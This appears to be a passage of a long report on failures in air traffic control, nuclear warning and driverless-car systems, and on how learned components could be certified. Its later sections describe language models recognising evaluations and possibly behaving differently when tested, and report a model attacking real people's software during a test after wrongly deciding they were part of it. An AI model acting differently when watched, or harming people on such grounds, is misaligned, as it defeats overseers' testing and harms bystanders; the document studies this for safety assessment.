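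The British failure of 28 August 2023 is much harder to blame on old equipment, because NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, had put the software responsible into service in 2018. The software extracted from each flight plan the part of the route that crossed British airspace. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris whose route included two navigation points named DVL, one in North Dakota and the other in Normandy. The software matched the wrong one, could not produce a sensible British segment, and shut down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same program, received the same plan and also shut down, all within about twenty seconds. Ariane 5 had lost its two guidance units in the same way in 1996.

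Controllers could still see and talk to aircraft, but staff had to enter flight plans by hand, and NATS cut traffic sharply. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, according to the independent review that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority published in 2024. The review also found that the on-call engineer needed about an hour and a half to reach the site for a restart that nobody could do remotely, and that NATS did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer's engineers, who knew the code, then found the problem quickly. The software was conventional and a programmer could read it, but it was in effect opaque until NATS contacted the engineers who knew it.

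The program had handled about 15 million flight plans without a failure before this one. By the rule of three, that record rules out a failure rate above one in 5 million plans. At roughly 3 million plans a year, the record was compatible with a shutdown as often as every twenty months.

Newark is the strongest case for blaming age. In July 2024 the FAA moved control of the airport's arrivals and departures from Long Island to Philadelphia, but the radar data still came through New York over telecommunications lines. On 28 April 2025 a line failed, the backup did not take over, and controllers lost radar and radio for up to 90 seconds. It happened again on 9 May. The FAA blamed ageing copper and installed fibre. A worn line triggered the failure, but the move had made controllers in Philadelphia depend on that line, and a working backup would have prevented the outage. The length of the outage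 also understates the disruption, because delays lasted for weeks.

The same control room lost its primary circuit again on 21 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Modernization Is Getting Smarter, Faster And More Expensive*, reports that the FAA then discovered that unrelated construction had severed the backup fibre between New Brunswick and Newark, and the failure disrupted traffic across the Northeast. The construction would have severed a new cable too. It is more worrying that the FAA found the broken backup only after the primary failed. If a primary line fails twice a year on average and nobody notices a dead backup for three months, the chance that the primary fails in that time is about 39%. Regular tests of the backup reduce that risk whether the lines are copper or fibre.

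### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 on a Friday afternoon, radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic. The agency halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) gives a three-day total of more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million passengers.

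The government's first explanation was age. ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy that evening blamed old technology that had become overloaded, but conceded that officials were "still working on the details". Two days later he said "we have to get off old network, old telecom", according to CBS News' *Ground stop proves "we have to get off old network* (2026). Unnamed sources had meanwhile blamed a network update, which they said had led to a reboot, a crash and an outage, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026).

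According to Halldale's summary of the FAA's statement, equipment at two sites flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The sites were a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network settled once L3Harris blocked both. The FAA nevertheless attributed the instability to its legacy network rather than to modernization. The legacy network uses time-division multiplexing, an older method that gives each signal a fixed slot on a shared line. The FAA added that none of its newly upgraded towers had gone down, but this is weak evidence that modernization was not the cause, because the affected facilities it listed were en route centres and approach control rooms, not towers.

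These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone changed the network, which produced a flood that old equipment could not handle. The accounts differ over which part of that sequence was the cause.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House committee on 1 December that a technician had first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. According to his account in MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the technician returned on 13 November and had trouble again because the fibre-optic line he was connecting to had a fault. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a cascade on a backup copper line that spread through the network. The faulty line was thus the modern one, and the old copper line carried the cascade onward. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide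 ground stop* (2026) describes the bad installation as the preliminary root cause, so the finding may change.

The companies disagree about whose equipment was at fault. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the router manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the new device, replied that the device was not a router and had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) also reports that HPE says it is not the manufacturer L3Harris asked for the change. The device was replacing a twenty-year-old Cisco router, and Cisco has declined to comment.

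Duffy's account had changed substantially by 2 December. He told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and monitored the network inadequately, and he accepted that the FAA should have supervised the company better. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) adds that his department then asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor, including possible misrepresentations about testing before deployment. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and disputed Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs.

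This evidence firmly supports both change and a latent fault as causes. Bedford himself spoke of a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements combined at once. Age may have contributed, but nobody has yet shown whether newer equipment would have withstood the same flood. Such a failure doesn't require old equipment. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) describes a 2009 outage, on a network less than ten years old, that delayed 820 flights. The inspector general traced it to a router that a technician from the same contractor, then called Harris, had misconfigured.

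A better argument for blaming age is that it forced the change. L3Harris was in El Dorado because copper lines are becoming, in its words, "increasingly unsupportable". If the network had not aged, nobody would have been installing a router there that Friday. Anyone classifying failures who traces causes back far enough will find obsolescence behind many changes, so it helps to record the reason for each change separately from the change itself. Someone deciding whether to modernize needs both entries to see the harm done by having waited as well as the risk of acting.

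The record of earlier installations was less reassuring than it seemed. According to Burke, the government said that 68 similar devices had been installed without problems. MPR News mentions another new router, in Texas, that also malfunctioned, and even 68 clean installations would rule out only a failure rate above 4.4%. Bedford counted 3,700 completed conversions from copper to fibre and 1,500 still to do. One nationwide failure in 3,700 would imply about a one-in-three chance of another before the work is finished, if the remaining sites resembled the earlier ones and the FAA had learned nothing. On about 60 similar routers, the FAA has since switched off the broadcast function that caused the flood, which should lower that chance.

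### False alarms and silent missiles

The nuclear cases contain even less evidence against old equipment. In October 1960, a US missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, had only just entered service. As the Moon rose over Norway, the radar's beam reached it, and the echoes came back about two and a half seconds later. The designers had not provided for echoes from that far away, and the computers processed them as missiles. Schlosser (2013) recounts in *Command and Control* that the system reported a 99.9% certainty of attack. Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York that week.

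The Soviet Union had a similar accident on 26 September 1983 with satellites that had entered service only the year before. Their sensors registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust, and the system reported five launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, ground radars showed nothing, and he did not yet trust the new system. A long operating record would have given him more reason to believe it. In both cases, engineers had built the sensor by conventional means, and it then encountered a natural event that their tests had not covered. Learned components have the same weakness when an input differs from their training data.

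NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 came from its own computers. On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario appeared as a live Soviet attack on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the bomber command. The military launched fighters before officers checked directly with the radars and satellites and found no missiles. NORAD then built a separate site for testing. On 3 June 1980, the displays showed attacks whose size kept changing, from 2 missiles to 200 or more. NORAD's computers constantly tested the lines by sending messages with zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and a failed 46-cent chip was changing some of those zeros to twos. The false alarm recurred three days later, while engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find the cause.

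The 1980 false alarm is a poor example of failure from obsolescence, because chips fail at every age and a new chip with the same defect would have produced the same alarm. The more serious mistake was in the system's design. The system sent messages that differed from a real warning only in their digits, and it did not check them against the original data.

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the US land-based force, for most of an hour. Five underground control centres monitor each squadron, and each centre sends its signals in its own time slot. A badly fitted circuit card had worked loose in one centre, which then sent its signals at the wrong times and interfered with the others. Sixteen years later, a device in Arkansas disrupted the FAA's network in a similar way. In both cases,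 one malfunctioning unit on a shared line took down equipment that was working properly, and the crews or controllers could see only that they had lost contact.

### Automation that the crew had not heard of

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new conventional software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft pitching up too steeply. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Late in development, Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail surface each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor, which mechanics had fitted a day or so earlier, triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines crash followed in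 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Boeing's engineers wrote the rules for MCAS and could have predicted from them what a bad sensor would do, so the MAX was not opaque by the definition used here, although people often cite it as a warning about opaque automation. The Lion Air pilots could not have predicted it, because nobody had told them that MCAS existed. Another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the night before the crash. They didn't know about MCAS either, but they switched off the electric motor that moved the tail surface and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS by the time of their flight and also switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the surface by hand.

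The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are evidence against new automation, but not for or against machine learning. They also show that readable code does not protect against failure if the person who has to act has never seen a description of what it does.

### What larger samples show

Eleven famous events make a poor sample, and several studies have used better ones. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems for *Out of Control* (second edition, 2003). It assigned each incident to the stage at which its main cause arose:

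| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |

Nearly two-thirds of the main causes (22 of 34) were present before the equipment began normal operation. Age has no separate category, but failures from wear would fall under operation and maintenance, so they account for at most about 15%. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 34 incidents. The true share for later changes, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 38%.

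*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed outages of Tandem computers, which businesses bought because they could survive the failure of any single part. Gray excluded about a third because they came from immature products. Of the rest, 42% came from operating, configuring and maintaining the machines, 25% from software and 18% from hardware. Tandem's duplicated parts kept many hardware faults from causing outages, so hardware would cause a larger share of outages in a system without good backup parts.

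*Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) reports that Google's engineers traced roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. The sample behind that figure is unpublished, and Google changes its software all day. An agency that updates a system twice a year has far fewer chances to cause an outage that way.

The ranking of causes also depends on whether we count failures or the time lost to them. *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (Kuhn, 1997) covers two years of large US telephone outages. Human error caused about half of them, hardware 19% and software 14%. Overloads caused only 6% of the outages but 44% of the total time customers lost. The ground stop of November 2026 was also an overload, and a table with one row per event gives it the same weight as a 90-second loss of radar.

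In all three studies that report a figure for hardware or maintenance, ageing could account for less than a fifth of failures, and some of those failures came from young parts. This is evidence against treating age as the main danger. The samples contained few or no learned components, so they provide no evidence about opacity.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the largest public record of learned components acting on their own where people can die. Waymo carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its cars use trained models to recognize objects, predict what other road users will do and choose a path, but they also use conventional software and backup hardware, so their record is evidence about the whole system rather than the models alone.

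Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. By September 2025, after 127 million miles, Waymo reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes. The researchers had an interest in the result, but US regulators require companies to report such crashes, so outsiders can check the basic counts.

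This is good evidence that a system built around learned components can outperform people at a hard and varied task, but it does not show that such a system is reliable enough for air traffic control or nuclear command. At an average of 15 miles an hour, 127 million miles is about 8.5 million hours. Even if a given kind of failure had never occurred in that time, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at one per 2.8 million hours, about 350 times the airliner target of one per billion hours.

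The individual failures are more informative here than the averages. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its fallback for a minor crash and pulled over to the roadside. This dragged her about twenty feet and made her injuries worse.

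Waymo's fleet had a common-cause failure on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. So many asked at once that the staff fell behind, and cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Human drivers also handle dark lights badly, but they don't depend on a shared remote team.

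A third problem comes closest to the usual worry about opacity. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars repeatedly passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software, but the district reported further violations, and in December the company issued a software recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. Conventional software can also take several attempts to repair, but with a learned component engineers often have no single wrong line of code to correct, and they can judge a repair only by testing it in many more encounters with school buses.

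### Why the counts cannot settle the question

The most serious gap is exposure, the hours of service that old and new equipment each contributed. Suppose old equipment provides 90% of an agency's hours of service and causes 60% of its failures. It causes more failures in total, but the new equipment fails six times as often per hour. Nobody has published these hours for the FAA's network or for nuclear warning systems, and the FAA's sustainability ratings don't record them. For failures caused by change, exposure is the number of changes made, and the 3,700 line conversions are a rare case in which someone has given that number.

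The sample is biased towards famous failures too. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in a report to the US Senate on false missile alerts, counted 147 false alarms in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way, and 3,703 lesser ones. Histories of the period discuss perhaps three of them, and the rest might have had different causes. The sample also leaves out cases where ageing parts were replaced just in time, because there was no failure to classify.

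The people who classify a failure often have money or blame at stake. Days before the November ground stop, the administration was seeking $30 billion for air traffic control. Afterwards it asked for $50 billion. NPR reports that when a congressman asked Bedford why the figure had risen, he said the answer was above his pay grade. Blaming old technology supports that request, while blaming bad installation supports closer supervision of a contractor, which costs much less. L3Harris benefits if the routers were incompatible, whereas HPE benefits if L3Harris configured its device wrongly. None of them need be dishonest, since most failures have enough causes for each party to find one that suits its interests. An agency can limit the problem by giving the logs to people with no stake in the outcome and having them record all the causes before anyone names the main one.

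Opacity is the hardest cause to count because agencies have put so few learned components in control of high-consequence systems. The FAA's SMART, an AI-supported tool that forecasts congestion, began limited operation in September 2026, but it only makes recommendations, and the FAA says it had no connection with the November outage. Zero failures in almost no hours of control would be consistent with nearly any failure rate. Even a much longer record could miss failures caused by opacity if investigators used the old categories, because they could easily record a model's unexplained mistake as a bad sensor reading or an operator's error. Investigators would need to save the exact model version and its inputs, then rerun them to see whether the mistake recurs and whether anyone can explain it.

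## What evidence a learned component needs

Learned components have almost no service record in high-consequence systems, so an agency must gather evidence before installing one. Aviation has a demanding process for gathering such evidence about conventional software, but it transfers badly to machine learning, and the reasons show what kind of evidence is needed instead.

### How conventional software earns approval

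RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C in 2011 for software aboard aircraft. A companion document, DO-278A, covers ground systems such as air traffic control. Under DO-178C, engineers first assess how much harm a software failure could do, then assign the software one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

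Much of the work goes into linking the system's purpose to individual lines of code. Suppose an air traffic system must warn a controller when two aircraft are about to come too close. Engineers break that requirement into smaller ones for the software, then into requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They record the links in both directions, so a reviewer can trace any line to the requirement it serves. If a line serves none, the engineers must remove it or explain it.

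Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might raise an alert if two aircraft are close, converging and not already under an alert. Its three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough for level A. If the tests miss some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

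DO-178C doesn't estimate the probability that software will fail. It relies instead on a chain of evidence linking requirements to code, because nobody could run enough test hours to measure that probability directly. A known weakness is that the chain can show that the code meets the requirements, but not that the requirements suit the conditions the system will face. For example, Ariane 5's guidance software shut down exactly as its specification required.

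### What training does to the chain

In conventional work, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, designers can derive each detailed requirement from the one above it and justify the step. They can't do this for a learned component, because its detailed requirements are the numbers set by training. In a network with 13,000 of these numbers, nobody can name the requirement that the 8,000th serves or say what the network would do without it.

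Code coverage is also uninformative for a neural network. The short program that runs a network multiplies, adds, replaces negative results with zero and repeats, so one or two tests will execute every statement but reveal almost nothing about the network's behaviour. Engineers could count each check for a negative result as a decision, but a network with 300 such checks has about 10^90 combinations of outcomes, too many to test.

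The top-level requirement may itself be vague, because engineers often choose machine learning for tasks where nobody can write the rule, such as recognizing a runway in a photograph. The training examples then serve as part of the specification, so a wrong label amounts to a wrong requirement. If 0.5% of a million labels are wrong, the specification contains 5,000 errors.

Safety engineers also list the ways each part could fail and trace the effects. The FAA warns that engineers may not be able to identify a neural network's abnormal behaviour in advance, so the list could omit an unknown number of failures.

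The FAA treats a trained model as a mathematical function and the software that computes it as ordinary software. Developers can therefore still use DO-178C to show that the computer calculates the function correctly, but they need other evidence to show that it is the right function.

The FAA and NASA have been developing an alternative that requires three properties. Intent means that the stated behaviour is what people want, correctness means that the system produces that behaviour, and innocuity means that anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Tracing and coverage protected innocuity by exposing code that nobody had asked for.

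### How far testing can go

For the most dangerous functions, heavy testing cannot replace an understanding of how a component works, as the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To show that a component meets the airliner target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, testers would need three billion failure-free hours, by the rule of three.

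Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with ten thousand, and testers can rarely afford more than ten. They also considered fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six real programs, they found that the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

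In simulation, a thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would get through three billion hours in 125 days. But those hours include only the traffic and weather that the simulator models. If its developers overlooked moonrise, as the designers of the Thule radar did, running it longer will not test the component against it. A claim of one in a billion still needs other evidence that the simulation resembles the real world closely enough to support it.

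Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. The exception could apply to a model that assesses missile warnings, since serious ones are rare, but even the monthly case requires about 14 million test inputs. Each must be drawn from the conditions the system will really meet and have a known right answer, and nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack on the United States. Butler and Finelli add that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

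Testing works much better for less demanding reliability claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is practical in at least some meaningful cases, and that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Aviation regulators classify failures as "major" if they noticeably reduce safety margins or increase a crew's workload, and generally want them to occur less than once per 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes 300,000 hours without such a failure. A hundred workstations running beside the old system, with no influence on traffic, would accumulate those hours in 125 days.

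That result would apply only to one frozen version of the model, under the conditions of those 125 days. Retraining restarts the count, as a new release does for conventional software, but it is harder to show that a change to a neural network has not affected the tested behaviour.

### Declaring a domain and filling it with data

Test results apply only to conditions like those tested, so the developer has to declare those conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants evidence that an AI-based system works "within its declared operational domain". For a model that predicts conflicts between aircraft, the declaration might give ranges for altitude, speed, the number of aircraft in a sector, the interval between radar updates and the severity of the weather.

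The developer then has to show that the data are complete and representative for this domain. Data are complete if they cover every part of the domain, and representative if they contain each situation about as often as it will occur in service. A representative sample of a year's traffic consists mainly of routine flights, with hardly any radio failures during thunderstorms. A dataset built to include plenty of those failures overstates how often they happen. Developers therefore usually need both kinds, a complete dataset to look for weaknesses and a representative one to estimate an error rate. EASA has sponsored research on practical measures of both properties.

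The data needed to cover every combination of conditions grows quickly. Ten variables with five bands each make 9.8 million combinations, so a million recorded situations must leave at least 8.8 million of them empty. Engineers can instead cover every pair of bands, of which there are only 1,125. This is sensible, but it can miss failures that occur only when three conditions coincide. The flight plan that shut down the British system in 2023 was valid, and the problem was how its parts combined.

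The list of variables also contains only what somebody thought of, so a developer can collect data for every combination on it and still miss a condition such as radar echoes from the Moon. Conditions also change after approval, as traffic grows and drones enter airspace that had none. The FAA expects designers to consider the conditions a model will operate in over its whole life, and to treat any departure from them during service as a safety matter.

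### Proving things about a network

Mathematical verification can cover every input in a range at once, while testing examines one input at a time. The classic demonstration used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to a family of systems that the FAA developed to succeed the collision warnings in today's airliners. Given the position and movement of a nearby aircraft, ACAS Xu advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

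The original ACAS Xu stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which engineers had computed by optimizing over a mathematical model of encounters. The table was too big for some avionics. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained small neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Researchers went on to study a version with 45 networks. Each took five numbers (distance, two angles and two speeds) and produced a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice. The networks were research prototypes, and the published standard for ACAS Xu kept the tables.

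A toy network shows how a proof works. It takes in a distance d, in miles. One unit computes d − 4, another computes 6 − d, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Subtracting the first unit's output from the second's gives an alarm score, which engineers want to be positive at any distance up to 3 miles. In that range, the first unit gives zero and the second gives 6 − d, so the score is 6 − d, which is at least 3. This proves that the score is positive at every distance from 0 to 3 miles, including distances nobody tested.

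Once we know which units give zero, the rest of a network like this is ordinary linear algebra. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, hence the 10^90 combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids trying them all. The program searches for an input that breaks the rule, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities. It temporarily allows units to have inconsistent values, repairs them as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. If the search runs out of possibilities, no such input exists and the rule is proved.

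The researchers proved, for 42 of the networks, that "no turn" never gets the best score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For another rule, which limited how the advice could change when the aircraft were far apart in height, the program found an input that broke it. Engineers can use both proofs and counterexamples like these. One proof about a single network took around fifty hours of computing time.

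Verification tools have improved greatly since then. Many now calculate a loose range of possible values for each unit in the network, check whether the worst case obeys the rule, and split the problem into smaller parts where it doesn't. In recent rounds of a yearly verification competition, the best tools settled nearly all of 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes each. Competitors have also handled image networks with millions of parameters, and in one case more than a hundred million.

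Tools prove much weaker claims about those large networks, though. ACAS Xu's inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as inequalities, but nobody can write "there is an aircraft in this picture" as inequalities over pixels. Researchers instead prove that tiny changes to one particular picture leave the network's answer the same, and the proof doesn't cover other pictures. Katz, Barrett and colleagues also showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so in practice the worst cases can become impractical to solve as networks grow.

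A proof also assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this rounding to construct inputs that made supposedly verified networks fail. Verification also can't make up for a badly chosen rule, a weakness it shares with DO-178C.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

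Since developers can't foresee everything, it would help if a component could flag inputs unlike those it was trained on. A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that the confidence of common kinds of network can approach 100% as an input moves further from the training data.

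Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples, or how much several trained networks disagree about it. Some detectors instead use a model trained to estimate how likely an input is, but this can fail in strange ways. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of things such as animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

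When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the FAA's 44,000 or so daily flights has an unfamiliar flight plan, and that the detector catches nearly all of those but also flags 1% of the ordinary ones. Staff would see about 440 false flags a day and four real ones, and after a few weeks they would probably stop checking carefully. A developer should therefore report the number of false alarms per shift as well as the share of unfamiliar inputs caught, and should measure both on kinds of unfamiliar input that were not used to build the detector.

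Simple checks filter out some false alarms better than a learned component does. A rule that rejected echoes from beyond the radar's useful range would have prevented the false alarm that the Moon caused at Thule, and a programmer could have written that rule in an afternoon once someone had thought of it.

### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Complete success would remove the network's opacity, and researchers sometimes achieve this for very small networks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a tiny network added numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had learned to use trigonometry, which they confirmed by altering the parts involved.

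Researchers can only partly trace how large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and generate text on request, produce their answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. In one example, an Anthropic model added 36 and 59 using one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one. A model's account of its own reasoning is thus weak evidence about what it computed.

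By 2026 developers were using such tools in safety assessments. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during test conversations for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. A second model scored the findings from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the state to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the conversations scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

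No one could have learned that much from the model's answers alone. But cheema (2026) complains, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. To measure that, researchers have to suppress the internal state and see what the model does differently. Anthropic had tried this in 2025 on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases misbehaviour increased.

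Interpretability is better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. If researchers find a dangerous mechanism and confirm it by intervening, they have a strong reason to reject the component. If they find none, their tools may have missed one. A clean result can support a safety case, but only along with a measure of how often the same tools find problems planted on purpose.

### Three kinds of model and the trouble with tests

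How much of this evidence an agency can get depends heavily on the kind of model.

| | Small frozen network | Forecasting model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ACAS Xu research networks | Prediction of airspace congestion | Assistant that summarizes warnings |
| Inputs | A few measured quantities | Traffic, weather and schedules | Almost any text |
| Standard for a right answer | A rule or a trusted table | What happens later | Often human judgment |
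| Mathematical proof | Useful rules are provable | Mostly simple limits on outputs | Hardly any useful rule to prove |
| Best source of evidence | Proof plus dense testing | Scores against outcomes | Realistic trials, with restrictions |

One advantage of forecasting models is that an agency can check their predictions against what happens. If a model gives a 70% chance of congestion on 1,000 separate occasions, congestion should follow on roughly 670 to 730 of them, and the agency can find out within weeks whether it does. Traffic managers who act on a forecast may prevent the congestion and make a good forecast look wrong, so the agency needs a test period in which nobody acts on the forecasts. A good average can also hide poor forecasts of the few severe storms that matter most. A model that estimated the chance of a nuclear attack would have only a long run of days without an attack to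 learn from.

Language models raise a problem that a network with five numeric inputs does not, because they can pick up signs that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

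Test results are evidence of a component's reliability in service only if it behaves there as it did in the test. Suppose a model passes 30,000 trials without a failure. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate. But if the model identifies 96% of the trials as possible tests, and might behave differently when it doesn't, only the other 1,200 trials show how it behaves in that case, and the limit rises to 1 in 400. This limit is pessimistic, because the model may identify a possible test without changing its behavior. But someone would have to show that its behavior doesn't change, and more trials of the same kind can't show that.

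Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut their pollution only during those tests, which US regulators exposed in 2015. Researchers later found the responsible code in the cars' software. A language model could also behave differently during tests without anyone having intended it, and there may be no comparable section of code to find.

Mistaking a real situation for a test may be worse than the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who were not involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would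 harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

In 1979, NORAD's screens showed an exercise as a real attack. A language model that helped to assess warnings could make the opposite mistake and treat a real attack as an exercise, and a high score in exercises would not make this mistake less likely.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Regulators have accepted most of this diagnosis, but nobody has finished writing the rules. The closest equivalent to DO-178C for machine learning is ED-324, which the European body EUROCAE publishes jointly with its American counterpart, SAE International, which numbers it ARP6983. It is meant to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems. It sets new objectives for the model and the data processing the model needs, and leaves the existing standards in force for the rest of the system.

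SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, describes a first edition limited to models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. The edition goes no higher than level C, or the equivalent for ground systems, so developers can't use it where a failure would be worse than "major". That limit is close to the most that testing can show, since an agency could collect 300,000 failure-free hours but not three billion. The draft leaves out security and human factors. Language models also fall outside its scope, because they learn mostly by predicting unlabelled text and then, usually, by reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts to rewards for its outputs.

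An early ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

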